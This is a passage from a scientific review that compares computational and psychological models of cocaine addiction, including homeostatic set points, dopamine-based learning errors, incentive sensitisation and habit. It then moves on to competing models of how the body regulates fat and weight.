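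The simulated agents behaved the same way. The model gives a shock a fixed penalty, which the agent weighs against the value of the drug. Suppose the expected penalty is 5,000 and each dose again adds 20 to h. If the set point is 100, the first dose of a session brings a reward of 3,600, so the agent stays away from the lever. If the set point is 200, the same dose brings 7,600 and is worth the risk. An agent with a raised set point therefore presses occasionally and discovers that the shocks have stopped, while an agent with a normal set point may never find out. Both agents respond sensibly to the threat, but they differ in how much they need the drug.

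Explaining relapse required another assumption. In 2011 Mihindou and colleagues gave rats long access to cocaine, then tested them with the lever disconnected, in five 45-minute blocks a day for ten days. The rats stopped pressing during the first two blocks of the first day. At the start of each later block, the experimenters injected a priming dose of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 mg of cocaine, and the rats began pressing again, more so after larger doses.

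To reproduce this, Keramati and colleagues let the agent use its own internal state as a cue. In the first two blocks, the agent has no cocaine in its body and learns that the lever doesn't work in that condition. But when it was under the influence in the past, pressing brought cocaine, and it hasn't yet learned otherwise. A priming dose puts it under the influence again, so it tries the lever again. The model also explains why pressing peaked only five to ten minutes after the 1 mg dose. Such a large dose pushes h past the set point, and the agent has no reason to take more until h has come down.

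Over the ten days, priming gradually lost its effect in both the rats and the simulation. In the model, this happens because the agent learns that the lever no longer delivers the drug in either state, while its set point is still raised. If someone then reconnected the lever, the agent would relearn that it delivers the drug in less than an hour and return to its escalated intake within one six-hour session. Keramati and colleagues listed this rapid return as a prediction but did not test it. If it holds for people, teaching a patient that cues no longer lead to the drug would reduce craving but give little protection once the drug was available again.

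### Earlier models and two new tests

As early as 1968, Roy Pickens and Travis Thompson explained the regular spacing of cocaine injections as a way of replacing what the body had cleared. Tsibulsky and Norman (1999), in *Satiety threshold*, gave this idea a simple equation. A rat takes another injection whenever the amount of cocaine in its body falls to a threshold. If the threshold is S, the dose is U and the half-life is t, an injection lifts the level to S + U, and the time until it falls back to S is

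T = t × ln(1 + U/S) / 0.693

With a threshold of 2 mg/kg and a half-life of 500 seconds, a rat that receives 2 mg/kg per injection should wait 500 seconds between injections. If it receives 1 mg/kg, it should wait about 290 seconds. This equation predicts timing well with only three quantities, but it can't explain how a rat learns to press the lever, or why it stops when the lever no longer works. In 2005 Ahmed and Koob produced another model, also without learning, in which a less responsive reward system drives the animal to take more.

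In these earlier models, the animal never lets the drug level fall much below the threshold, whereas in the 2017 model the level swings above and below the set point. When drive is the squared distance from the set point, a dose reduces drive only if h is more than half a dose below the set point. If a dose adds 40 and the set point is 100, the agent waits until h has fallen to about 80, and the next injection takes it to 120.

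Suppose the experimenter cuts the dose to an eighth without any signal. The agent waits until h reaches 80 as usual, but the injection raises h only to 85. This is well short of its target, so the agent presses as fast as it can until it has caught up, then settles into a new rhythm. An animal that treats 100 as a floor would be at 100 when it took its first weak dose, so it would have nothing to catch up on and would start pressing at a faster, steady rate.

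Keramati and colleagues tested this with 21 rats, which received 1 mg per injection in the first hour of a session and 0.125 mg in the second. After the cut, the first two intervals between injections were significantly shorter than those between the tenth and twentieth injections. This is the predicted burst, which the floor models don't produce. However, it lasted only two intervals, and animals often respond in a short burst when any expected reward suddenly shrinks or stops, so the rats may have been reacting partly to the surprise. Measuring dopamine or cocaine levels just before each press would test this more directly, since the 2017 model predicts that rats will press again at a lower level when the dose is large.

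The other test used existing data from 17 rats, which Ahmed's laboratory had tested with a wide range of doses. Each rat had a critical dose, the smallest for which it would press the lever, and a maximum injection rate. The model predicts that rats with a higher set point will work for smaller doses, because their deficit is larger and even a little cocaine is worth the effort. They should also reach higher maximum rates, because they have a higher level to maintain. As predicted, rats with lower critical doses had higher maximum rates (p < 0.01).

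The correlation could also arise among rats with identical set points. Suppose two rats each need 3 mg of cocaine an hour, but one finds pressing the lever easier and will work for 0.05 mg, while the other won't work for less than 0.1 mg. At these critical doses, the first needs 60 injections an hour and the second needs 30. The correlation is better evidence against the idea that the rats vary only in how strongly cocaine affects them. A rat that got half the effect from each milligram would need twice the dose before it started pressing, but it would also need twice as much cocaine an hour, so its maximum rate would be the same.

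### How much the simulations prove

Keramati and colleagues reproduced all the experiments with a single set of parameter values, except that they varied the starting set point to model differences between rats, so they are less likely to have tuned the model to fit each result. But the rates at which the set point rises and recovers were free parameters, and Wee and colleagues had already shown where escalation begins, so the model reproduces the three-hour threshold but does not independently predict it. The model does predict that, with three hours of access a day, a rat whose intake has already escalated will stay at its raised level, while a rat whose intake has not escalated will stay at its low one. Both results would follow if the set point neither rose nor recovered on that schedule.

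A recent experiment, *Incentive salience, not psychomotor sensitization or tolerance, drives escalation of cocaine self-administration* (Ramborger, Mosquera and colleagues, 2026), casts some doubt on the threshold. It gave 37 genetically diverse rats ten two-hour sessions followed by a series of six-hour ones. The rats already took more cocaine in the second two-hour session than in the first, although two hours should have been too short for escalation. But these rats were new to the lever, so part of the early rise may have come from learning how to get the drug. The agents in the 2017 simulations had already learned this when the simulations began. Most of the data behind those simulations came from Ahmed's own laboratory, but many other groups have also seen escalation with long access. Keramati and colleagues acknowledge that a small minority have not.

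### What is the regulated variable?

Nobody has identified h in a living brain. Dopamine in the nucleus accumbens is the obvious candidate. Rats taking cocaine hold their dopamine at a high and fairly steady level, and they are more likely to press again once it has dropped by a certain amount. After escalation, they hold it higher still. Keramati and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the brain regulates dopamine's effect on certain neurons in the nucleus accumbens, rather than dopamine itself. These neurons carry D1 dopamine receptors and become more active in response to dopamine. If long use of cocaine made them less active, a rat would need more dopamine to bring them back to the preferred level.

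They describe this proposal as preliminary, and the evidence has gaps. Recordings show that neurons in the region are less active after escalation, but not whether these are the D1 cells. The proposal also links a raised set point to a loss of D2 receptors. Some brain-imaging studies find this loss in people with addictions, and monkeys show it after long exposure to cocaine. Studies of rats have not consistently found it, though almost all the behavioural data for the model came from rats.

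The lack of an independent measure of deficit matters most before the first dose. In the model, an animal already at its set point would get no reward from cocaine, yet most laboratory rats learn to take it. Keramati and colleagues infer that most of these rats have a deficit, perhaps because bare cages give their reward systems too little stimulation. But they say that the only current measure of the deficit is drug-taking. Until someone can measure it another way, the model can fit either interest in cocaine or indifference to it, because researchers can assume whatever deficit matches the rat's behavior.

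If company, exploration and other natural rewards normally keep h near its set point, cocaine resembles a false sensor reading as well as moving the set point, because it supplies the signal those activities would have produced without the activities themselves. In the model, the signal and the need are the same thing, so cocaine does satisfy the agent.

### Other drugs

The team chose cocaine because rats regulate their intake of it precisely, and suggested that the model should also work for methamphetamine. *The dark side of emotion*, a review of addiction research, reports that in rats with long access to nicotine, as with heroin, intake and reward thresholds rise together. That fits a moving set point, but it doesn't show that the model's equations would predict when a rat takes its next dose of either drug.

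Extending this work to people could be difficult, as an earlier attempt to model human smoking shows. *A Computational Hypothesis for Allostasis* (Levy, Levy and colleagues, 2013) modified Ahmed and Koob's 2005 model so that both the set point and the baseline of the reward system could change over time. The virtual smoker escalated its use and responded to simulated treatments. But the model needed 21 changing quantities and many parameters, and there were no human measurements to check them against. For cocaine, there is some evidence that people adjust their intake to the dose, as rats do, but Keramati and colleagues found little quantitative data on how human use escalates.

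Newer models keep the basic ideas but do not settle this question. Tsibulsky (2026) applies the threshold approach to cocaine delivered on other schedules, such as those that require more presses for each successive injection. *Cognitive neurodynamics of affective disorders* (2026) simulates mood as an a-process minus a b-process with a fast and a slow component. In the simulation, mood drifts downwards when doses arrive before the b-process has recovered. This was a check that the model could reproduce the known pattern before it was applied to mood disorders, so it is not a new test of the theory in drug users.

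### Craving that grows during abstinence

In the 2017 model, abstinence can only lower the set point. A rat clears almost all its cocaine within a few hours, so its deficit should peak soon after that and then shrink. Ramborger and colleagues saw the opposite pattern in some rats' behavior. They filmed the rats for fifteen minutes before each session, while the levers were still out of reach, and counted how often each rat put its nose where the cocaine lever would appear. During the six-hour phase, the rats did this more after two or three days without cocaine than after a single night. They adjusted the count for how far each rat had moved, so general restlessness doesn't easily explain the difference.

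Other researchers have found a similar increase over longer periods of abstinence and call it the incubation of craving. Manu argues that this increase contradicts Tsibulsky and Norman's later work, in which rats seek cocaine only while the amount in their bodies lies between a lower and an upper threshold. The increase is just as hard to explain with a set point that recovers with time. Keramati and colleagues can explain why a priming dose brings back drug-seeking, but that explanation doesn't apply to an animal that seeks more cocaine after weeks without any.

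Ramborger and colleagues also gave each rat a fixed injection of cocaine at three stages and measured how much it ran about. By the end, 22 rats had become less responsive and 14 more responsive, but the two groups had taken similar amounts of cocaine. A rat's interest in the lever area did predict its intake until the last week or so, when the less interested rats caught up. The researchers conclude that attraction to drug cues drives escalation. But these results don't rule out a shifting set point, because running about doesn't measure reward and a rat with a larger deficit should also show more interest in the lever. The researchers themselves suggest that a shifting set point may contribute.

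The psychologists Francesco Rigoli and Giovanni Pezzulo think it is wrong to assume one set point for all situations. In *The traps of adaptation* (2023), they propose that the brain keeps a separate reference point for each context, such as home or church, and that drug use raises it only where the person takes the drug. If the person then stays away from that place, its reference point can stay high for years, and craving comes back when they return. They also object that craving can't grow in set-point models, because the difference in value between taking the drug and abstaining doesn't change as the set point rises. This objection doesn't apply to the 2017 model, in which the same dose is worth more to an agent with a larger deficit.

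Separate reference points can explain why an old drinking place brings back craving, but not why craving grows in the first weeks after stopping. Rigoli and Pezzulo concede that craving should also fall steadily in their model. They suggest that abstinence might feel worse for a while before it feels better, which would fit the data, but their model has no mechanism for this.

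## Is addiction a failure of wanting or learning instead?

Addiction could also develop without any set point moving. A drug might make the brain overreact to reminders of it, distort what the brain learns about the value of taking it, or turn drug-taking into a habit that persists regardless of what the user now wants. The first theory, called incentive sensitisation, deals most directly with craving that grows during abstinence.

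### Wanting and liking

Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed incentive sensitisation in 1993, when most researchers thought dopamine produced pleasure. Berridge had tested that belief by judging rats' pleasure from their facial reactions rather than from what they would work for. Rats, like human infants, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. He and his colleagues used a toxin to remove 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine from the nucleus accumbens and a neighbouring region. The rats stopped eating and drinking voluntarily, but when the experimenters put a sweet solution into their mouths, they licked their lips as much as normal rats do. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more eagerly, but they showed no more pleasure in it.

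From this, Robinson and Berridge concluded that dopamine produces wanting, the motivational pull of a reward and its cues, and that liking, the pleasure of consuming it, depends on something else. Repeated, spaced doses of a drug also make some individuals' dopamine systems respond more strongly to it, and this sensitisation can last for years. If dopamine produces wanting, the drug and its cues should grow more attractive to these people even if they feel no deficit and enjoy the drug no more than before, or less.

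A sensitised system overreacts in bursts rather than constantly, mostly to cues and in places where the person expects the drug. Robinson and Berridge give the example of flight attendants who smoke. They typically don't crave a cigarette during a long flight, but start to as the plane nears its destination.

The theory also offers a reason why craving can rise in the weeks after someone stops using a drug. Heavy use causes both tolerance and sensitisation, and the sensitisation can stay hidden until the tolerance wears off. When researchers tested rats 30 days after their last session of six-hour daily access to cocaine, they found sensitisation in both dopamine release and movement. Early experiments had seemed to show that rats with this much access did not become sensitised.

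A ten-year study of drinkers is evidence that wanting and liking can change separately in people. Those who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more as the years passed, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. People will even work for a dose they can't feel. In an experiment by Fischman, cocaine users chose between a button that delivered a very low dose of the drug and one that delivered salt water. They insisted that both were placebos and that they had sampled them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more.

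Rats can also come to want something painful. Experimenters used light to stimulate rats' amygdalas when the rats encountered a rod that gave mild electric shocks. Rats normally avoid such a rod after touching it once or twice, but these rats kept coming back and climbed over a barrier to reach it. Rats that received the same stimulation with sugar pursued sugar and ignored cocaine, while those that received it with cocaine did the reverse. The rod experiment shows that wanting can exist without liking, but it required direct brain stimulation. Robinson and Berridge expect that only a few extreme cases of human addiction involve a drug the person no longer likes at all.

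### How a bodily need changes wanting

In a healthy animal, needs adjust how attractive cues are. Mike Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, showed how fast this can happen. (Mike Robinson is not the Robinson who co-founded the theory.) They trained twelve rats with levers that slid into the cage. One lever always appeared just before a tube squirted a solution about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. The taste disgusted the rats, and they learned to turn away from the lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall. Another lever came before sugar, and they approached and nibbled it. A control lever predicted nothing.

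After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that together mimic a severe lack of sodium, a state these rats had never been in. The next day they presented the salt lever without any salt. The rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it the first time it appeared. They had only ever found the salt solution disgusting, so they could not have learned that it would now taste good. Their interest in the sugar lever and the control lever did not increase. When they tasted the salt again later that day, they showed about 40 times as many signs of pleasure as on any earlier day. After several days with normal sodium levels, the salt lever attracted them much less.

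The rats must have combined a memory, that this lever meant salt, with their present need. Mike Robinson and Berridge describe this with a formula from earlier work. If we leave out rewards further in the future, it reduces to

wanting now = learned value + log κ

where κ (kappa) represents the current state of the brain's wanting system. It equals 1 in the state in which the animal learned about the cue, so that log κ is zero. Suppose the salt lever has a learned value of −2. If a lack of sodium raises κ to 1,000, its logarithm in base 10 is 3, and the lever's value becomes +1 with no new learning. However, κ can't be the same for every cue, or the control lever would have become attractive too. It has to depend on what the cue predicts.

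This result is compatible with set points, because an agent that predicted how much sodium the lever would bring, and compared that with its deficit, would also approach the lever at once. It is evidence against theories in which a cue attracts an animal only because of the rewards that followed it in the past. However, in some earlier experiments, rats did not work for salt in the new state until they had tasted it again. Mike Robinson and Berridge think the immediate change requires a distinctive cue that can itself become attractive.

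The researchers also looked in other rats for a protein that appears in recently active neurons. The salt lever and the need for sodium together produced much more of it in the nucleus accumbens than the need alone. They suggest that a drug could directly amplify activity in the same circuit, so that its cues attract a user as strongly as if the body lacked something vital. This is an analogy, since the rats received no addictive drug. The rats' liking for salt also rose along with their wanting, so the experiment doesn't show that a drug can increase wanting alone. The evidence for that comes from the studies of dopamine.

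Some researchers accept the incentive-sensitization theory for stimulants such as cocaine but doubt that it covers heroin and other opioids, because they think opioid use doesn't require the dopamine system. Robinson and Berridge (2026), in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, argue that it does. Opioids can raise dopamine indirectly by suppressing cells that normally inhibit dopamine neurons. In heroin users, cues for the drug also strongly activate the same brain circuit. How much dopamine each opioid releases is less certain.

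### A learning signal that never reaches zero

David Redish placed the fault in learning. Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, started from temporal-difference learning, a standard method in which an agent keeps an estimate, V, of the future reward that each situation leads to. When the agent moves from situation k to situation l and receives a reward R, it calculates an error:

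δ = γ^d × [R(l) + V(l)] − V(k)

Here γ is the discount factor and d is the time the agent spent in situation k. The agent then corrects its estimate by a fraction η of the error:

V(k) ← V(k) + η × δ

If things turn out better than expected, δ is positive and the estimate rises. Once the estimate is right, δ is zero and learning stops. Dopamine neurons behave much like δ. They fire in a burst when an animal gets an unexpected reward, but not when a familiar cue has already predicted the reward.

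Cocaine raises dopamine through its chemical action, however well the user expects it. Redish represented this as a surge, D, that learning can't cancel:

δ = the larger of γ^d × [R(l) + V(l)] − V(k) + D, and D

The error can therefore never fall below D. Suppose food and a drug each give a reward of 10, no further reward follows either, η is 0.1 and we ignore discounting. The estimate for food approaches 10. If the drug adds a surge D of 1, its estimate passes 10 after 23 doses and then rises by 0.1 with every dose. It reaches about 20 after 123 doses and about 110 after 1,023.

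This growth depends on the rule that the error can't fall below D. If the agent only added D to the ordinary error, learning would stop when the estimate reached 11, and the agent would overvalue the drug by just 1.

In Redish's simulations, an agent with enough experience of the drug chose it over a larger natural reward, and was less deterred by a higher price than an agent seeking natural rewards was. This happened without withdrawal, a deficit or sensitisation. Keramati and Gutkin's proof that seeking reward keeps an animal stable requires the animal's estimates of outcomes to be right on average. In Redish's model, each dose of the drug increases the error in the agent's estimate.

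Redish thought it highly unlikely that values grow without limit, because the brain adapts to a drug. When he let each dose reduce dopamine's effect by 1 per cent, the agent behaved similarly but its values stayed finite. He also acknowledged that the model handles relapse poorly. If the drug stops coming, the agent's estimate fades back to zero, whereas real animals can quickly resume a behaviour they seemed to have given up. The salt experiment is another difficulty, because an agent that relied on stored values would have avoided the salt lever until it had tasted the salt in its new state.

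### Does a drug escape blocking?

Redish's model implies that a trained animal's dopamine surges twice, once at the cue and again when the drug arrives. Phillips and colleagues had found this pattern in the nucleus accumbens of rats trained with cocaine. *Disordered gambling* (2014), a review of gambling as an addiction, describes the results of tests in people as less clear. It also points out that, under the model, only drugs can create addiction, because natural rewards don't produce the second surge.

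A different prediction did worse. If an animal has learned to expect food after a tone, and a light is then added to the tone, the animal learns little about the light, an effect psychologists call blocking. In temporal-difference learning, blocking happens because the food arrives as expected, so there is no error to learn from. Cocaine should always produce a positive error, so a rat should learn about the light as well. But Panlilio and colleagues found blocking in rats that worked for cocaine.

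Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, thought nicotine would be a better test than cocaine. Cocaine makes dopamine linger but tends to quiet the neurons that release it, while nicotine increases the bursts that are thought to carry the error signal. They gave rats either food or infusions of nicotine. For ten days, some rats had a cue that predicted the reward, while others received the cue and the reward separately. For the next four days, every group received a second cue with the reward. The experimenters then tested whether the rats would press a lever just to turn on the second cue.

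| Reward | First cue had predicted the reward | First cue had not predicted it |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 59% of presses on the cue's lever | 69% |
| Nicotine | 57% | 55% |

An earlier predictor reduced learning about the second cue with food, as blocking requires, but made no significant difference with nicotine, as Redish's model predicts. However, neither nicotine group clearly preferred the cue's lever to one that did nothing, so these rats may have learned too little about the second cue for blocking to show. The difference between the food and nicotine results was also not quite statistically significant (p = 0.08). Seven rats made 74 per cent of their presses for the second nicotine cue, but the researchers selected this small group because it had responded most to the first.

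The prediction failed for cocaine. *A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (2009) revises Redish's model by drawing on the moving-baseline account. It keeps the surge but adds a reward threshold that rises after long exposure to the drug. The revised model predicts that blocking will occur with cocaine. It also agrees with animal experiments on drug-seeking under punishment, and accounts for greater impulsiveness towards ordinary rewards after long drug use.

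### Has drug-taking become a habit?

Psychologists distinguish habits from goal-directed actions by what happens when the outcome loses its value. Someone who opens the fridge to get milk won't open it if they know the milk has run out, but someone who opens it from habit may do so anyway. The neuroscientists Barry Everitt and Trevor Robbins argue that drug-taking starts as a goal-directed action and becomes a habit with practice, as control passes from the lower part of the striatum, which contains the nucleus accumbens, to an upper, outer part. *Addiction is Not a Natural Kind* (2013) notes that this account and incentive sensitisation agree that drugs first act on the same dopamine system, but disagree about what that system does and where the lasting change occurs.

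In 2016 Karen Ersche and colleagues tested for habits in 72 people with cocaine addiction and 53 without it, in a study reprinted with notes in Science in the Classroom's *How cocaine addiction can change the brain*. Participants learned which of two buttons earned points when they saw a picture of an animal. The experimenters then told them that some outcomes no longer earned anything, and asked them to respond only to the pictures that still led to points. The cocaine users responded to the worthless pictures more often than the other participants did, but both groups responded to the valuable pictures about equally often. Differences in the ability to follow such instructions, measured in a separate test, did not fully explain the result.

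The result was different when participants pressed pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. After the experimenters openly disconnected one wrist, the cocaine users made no more unnecessary presses for that wrist than the other group. But they were worse at avoiding real shocks to the other wrist. So the study found stronger habits only when people were working for a reward. It also compared people who already used cocaine with people who did not, so it can't show whether the drug caused the habits.

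Poor learning might have produced the same result, because people who never firmly learned what each button earned would have trouble adjusting when the outcomes changed. In Ersche's study, poor learning and stressful life events each predicted habitual responding more strongly than cocaine addiction did. Lim, Cardinal and colleagues (2019) examined this explanation in *Impairments in reinforcement learning do not explain enhanced habit formation*. They used a learning rule much like Redish's ordinary one to estimate how far each person changed an expectation after feedback. Cocaine users changed theirs less, but this slower learning was not enough to explain their habits.

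Anna Konova, whose team's work is reported in Scimex's *People with cocaine addictions have weaker brain reward signals*, argues that people who don't track reward signals properly find it harder to give up something that has stopped being rewarding. That could make behaviour persist without a stronger habit system. Her account places the problem in how people learn from rewards in general, whereas Redish's model changes only what they learn about the drug.

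Robinson and Berridge object more broadly that people with addictions often have to find money, locate a seller and negotiate a purchase under changing conditions, which no fixed habit could do. They add that behaviour can survive a loss of value because the person still wants the outcome intensely, so the standard test can't identify a habit by itself. The experiments on drug choice that Manu reviewed also support this objection. Habit may explain how a smoker lights a cigarette without noticing, but it explains less well why someone would go to great trouble to get one.

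Many people with addictions say they value the drug little, yet keep taking it. Keramati and Gutkin (2013), in *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit*, explain this by combining Redish's surge with habit. They suppose that the brain represents a choice at several levels, from an abstract plan down to particular movements, and that learning at each level is partly guided by the level above. A drug adds a surge at every step down from one level to the next.

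Suppose decisions are made at five levels, from an abstract plan at the top to movements at the bottom. The top level values the drug at 10, and the drug's surge adds 4 at each step down, giving values of 10, 14, 18, 22 and 26. A punishment worth 16 lowers these to −6, −2, 2, 6 and 10, so the abstract plan favors stopping, but the movements still have a positive value. With long practice, control tends to pass to the lower levels. Food adds no such surge, so all the levels eventually agree on its value. The surge inflates the drug's value at each level by only a limited amount, and the model can account for blocking, in which a cue that already predicts a reward prevents learning about a new cue.

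Recordings from rats over three weeks of cocaine use support the proposed order of learning. Drug cues triggered dopamine release in the lower striatum early on, but in the upper, outer part only after long training. When experimenters damaged the lower striatum on one side of the brain, the later release did not develop on that side. These results don't show, however, that rats hold conflicting values at different levels.

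### When brain stimulation outbids food

An animal can neglect a need without a long history of drug use. Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, gave hungry rats short daily sessions in which they could press for food or for electrical stimulation of the brain. Rats chose the stimulation, which supplied no energy, over the food they needed. A stronger competing motive can explain this choice even if the rats' set point for energy hadn't moved and their hunger hadn't failed.

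Keramati and Gutkin's bonus for pleasantness shows how this could happen in an animal that does track its needs. If drive is the square of the distance from the set point, a meal that restores 2 units is worth 12 to an animal 4 units below its set point and 16 to one that is 5 below. If a pulse of stimulation has a bonus of 15, the animal should prefer the pulse at first and switch to food as its hunger grows. But if it can get five pulses in the time it takes to eat one meal, they are worth 75, and the animal won't prefer the meal until it is about 20 units below its set point, when it may already be starving.

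Short sessions add to the danger because time spent pressing the lever reduces the only time available for eating. A rat with access to both the lever and food all day could press for hours and still have time to eat. The result shows that a strong reward can override a working regulatory system when pressing and eating compete for limited time, but not that it would do so under all conditions.

### Which observations separate these accounts from a moving baseline?

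Several well-known features of addiction fit almost all of these theories. A drug user may tolerate more punishment because the need for the drug has grown, because its cues have become more attractive, or because its learned value has risen. Escalating intake is similarly ambiguous, and telling the explanations apart requires more specific measurements.

The best evidence for regulation is that rats compensate for changes in dose. A stronger desire for cocaine doesn't by itself explain when a rat stops, and Redish listed this adjustment among the facts his model leaves out. Reward thresholds rise before intake escalates, which also favours a moving baseline. So does Willuhn's finding that L-DOPA, which restores dopamine, reverses escalation. If rats escalated because too much dopamine made them want cocaine, extra dopamine should have made them take more.

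Incentive sensitisation better explains relapse months after quitting, when there is little evidence that the baseline is still low. A lasting sensitivity to cues would explain why meeting an old friend or passing a familiar bar can trigger relapse. It would also explain why desire often centres on one drug, whereas a general shortage of reward should make many other rewards more attractive.

Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons, yet patients who have not started medication are less likely than other people to abuse drugs or develop behavioural addictions. If low dopamine were enough to drive people towards drugs, these patients should be especially vulnerable. But low dopamine also makes patients apathetic, so they might have a deficit without the motivation to relieve it. Among patients who take medicines that stimulate dopamine receptors directly, up to 45 per cent may experience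 strong new urges, which sometimes lead to compulsive gambling, shopping or binge eating.

The theories are easier to combine than their proponents' disagreements suggest. Koob and Le Moal allowed sensitisation a role in relapse, and Robinson and Berridge accept that withdrawal can make drug cues more attractive. In the formula from the salt experiment, suppose withdrawal multiplies κ by 10 and sensitisation multiplies it by 100. The logarithms of these factors add 1 and 2 to the cue's value. If the user has come to regard the drug as harmful and its cue has a learned value of −1, the cue is worth +2 during withdrawal and +1 afterwards, so the user is still drawn to it once withdrawal has passed.

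Researchers could test this combination by measuring reward thresholds and attraction to drug cues in the same rats, one day and one month after their last dose. If both changes occur, thresholds should return to normal while the cues stay as attractive or become more so. A treatment that raised a low baseline would then help most in the first days but do little about a cue encountered months later. If thresholds and attraction to cues instead rose and fell together, researchers would have less reason to suppose two separate changes.

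## Does the body defend a set point for fat?

Overeating can be a failure of set-point regulation only if the body has a set point for fat. The usual argument for one is that people match the energy they eat very closely to the energy they burn. Speakman and colleagues calculate that a typical 45-year-old man in western Europe gains half a kilogram a year by eating only 0.27 per cent more energy than he burns. But a body without a target would also end up close to balance, because a heavier body burns more energy. Fernández-Verdejo, Ravussin and Galgani (2025), in *Body weight regulation models in humans*, note that most adults' weight fluctuates by less than 5 per cent, and that this can be explained without feedback on appetite. Better evidence comes from experiments that force weight up or down and measure how appetite and energy use respond.

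### Three models of body fat

In 1953 the physiologist G. C. Kennedy suggested that fat tissue produces a signal, which the brain compares with a target. In 1994 researchers discovered a good candidate for that signal, leptin, a hormone that fat cells release in proportion to the amount of fat in the body. In the set-point model, losing fat lowers leptin, and the brain responds by increasing appetite and reducing the body's energy use. Gaining fat raises leptin and has the opposite effects.

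In the settling-point model, weight settles where energy intake and use balance, like the water level in a lake, without any target. Some researchers call this passive process "dynamic equilibrium" and use "settling point" for a body that actively but weakly controls its weight.

The dual-intervention model, which David Levitsky proposed and John Speakman developed, combines the other two. The body actively resists weight falling below a lower limit or rising above an upper one. Between these limits, weight drifts with food supply and habits. Someone whose limits are far apart can become obese without any part of the system malfunctioning.

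| Model | After forced weight loss | After forced overfeeding | When richer food becomes available and stays available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set point | Appetite rises above normal, energy use falls by more than the smaller body explains, and weight returns | Appetite falls below normal and weight returns | Weight hardly changes, unless the target or the sensor changes |
| Settling point | Appetite stays normal and weight slowly returns | Appetite stays normal and weight slowly returns | Weight rises to a new stable level |
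| Two intervention points | Strong resistance below the lower limit, slow passive return above it | Strong resistance above the upper limit, slow passive return below it | Weight rises, but not far beyond the upper limit |

### Measuring the strength of the defence

A single equation can describe both a passive body and one with a set point. *Models of body weight and fatness regulation* treats them as two ends of a range, which differ in how strongly the body reacts to a change in weight. Hall (2023), in *Physiology of the Weight Loss Plateau after Calorie Restriction, GLP-1 Receptor Agonism*, writes a person's change in daily food intake as

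ΔI = −P − k × ΔW

where ΔW is the change in weight from its starting level, P is the amount by which a treatment lowers intake, and k is the amount that appetite adds for each kilogram lost. Energy use also falls by about 25 kilocalories (kcal) a day per kilogram. Weight levels off when intake and energy use have fallen by the same amount, so

ΔW = −P / (k + 25)

In a passive body, k is zero. Hall sets it at 95 kcal a day, an estimate from patients taking SGLT2 inhibitors. These diabetes drugs make the kidneys pass glucose into the urine, so patients lose energy without noticing. They lose less weight than expected from the lost glucose because they unknowingly eat more. This is some of the best human evidence for active control, since a conscious reaction to dieting can't easily explain it.

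Suppose richer food leads someone to eat an extra 240 kcal a day (P = −240). They gain 2 kg if k is 95 and 9.6 kg if k is zero. Stronger feedback also corrects deviations sooner. If a kilogram of body weight stores about 7,500 kcal, half of any deviation disappears in about 6 weeks when k is 95, compared with about 30 weeks when k is zero.

### What happens after overfeeding?

When experimenters pump liquid food into an animal's stomach, the animal voluntarily eats less, and it stops eating altogether if they pump in enough. *The unidentified hormonal defense against weight gain* (Lund, Lund and colleagues, 2020) reviews experiments in which animals kept eating little after the infusions ended, until they returned to their starting weight. Two rhesus monkeys responded to prolonged overfeeding by eating nothing for up to 35 days. Nothing in a passive body would make an animal eat less than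 usual, so these experiments are strong evidence against the settling-point model. They aren't evidence for a single set point over two limits, because the extra food may have pushed the animals above an upper limit.

People also lose much of the weight they gain from overfeeding. In one experiment, identical twins each ate a surplus of 84,000 kcal and gained about 8 kg. After four months of living as they chose, they had lost 7 kg of it. In a 1995 study, volunteers overate for six weeks, then lost an average of 55 per cent of the added weight over the next six.

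The volunteers lost weight much faster than a passive body would. By Hall's figures, a passive body would lose about 13 per cent of the added weight in six weeks and a third in four months. A body with a k of 95 would lose about 49 per cent and 86 per cent over the same periods, which is close to what happened. The comparison is rough, because some of the early loss may have been water and some volunteers may have deliberately slimmed down. Higher energy use may also have contributed, since some overfeeding studies found that people burned more energy than their larger bodies could explain.

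People differ widely in how easily they gain weight. In the 1970s, Ethan Sims asked inmates of Vermont State Prison to overeat for ten weeks, and only a few gained weight readily. *Recent advances in understanding body weight homeostasis in humans* (Müller, Geisler and colleagues, 2018) reports that in studies of identical twins, weight gain varied three to six times more between pairs than within them. Genes therefore seem to affect how easily people gain weight, perhaps by setting a higher upper limit in some people.

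The body seems to resist small gains less. People in rich countries gain about half a kilogram on average over the winter holidays and don't lose all of it before the next ones. In one experiment, three days of overfeeding did not reduce how much people ate afterwards, but in another, 21 days reduced it sharply. The dual-intervention model predicts this difference if only the longer period pushed people past their upper limit. A set point that responds slowly could also produce it.

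### What happens after weight loss?

People with obesity who lose weight by dieting then burn about 15 to 20 per cent less energy a day than expected for their new size, according to Purnell and Le Roux (2025) in *Metabolic and appetitive regulation of adipocyte mass during treatment of obesity*. Someone expected to burn 2,000 kcal a day would burn only 1,600 to 1,700. The reduction lasts until the weight returns. Purnell and Le Roux therefore argue that dieting doesn't lower the set point, however long the person keeps to the diet.

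Hunger signals also stay raised after weight loss. *Dietary and Behavioral Strategies for Weight Loss and Weight Loss Maintenance* reports that when people with obesity lost about 13 per cent of their weight, their level of ghrelin, a gut hormone that increases hunger, rose by 23 per cent. After a year at the lower weight, it was still 16 per cent above its starting level.

These findings are a problem for the dual-intervention model. Under this model, someone with obesity who has lost a few kilograms should still be far above their lower limit, so nothing should resist the loss. Yet many such people struggle to lose even 5 per cent of their weight. Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues reply that only some trials have found increased hunger after dieting, and that people may feel hungry partly because they know they are on a diet. In one trial, people who ate few ultra-processed foods lost weight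 without an apparent change in appetite. This reply does not explain the extra fall in energy use, or why patients on SGLT2 inhibitors ate more without being on a diet.

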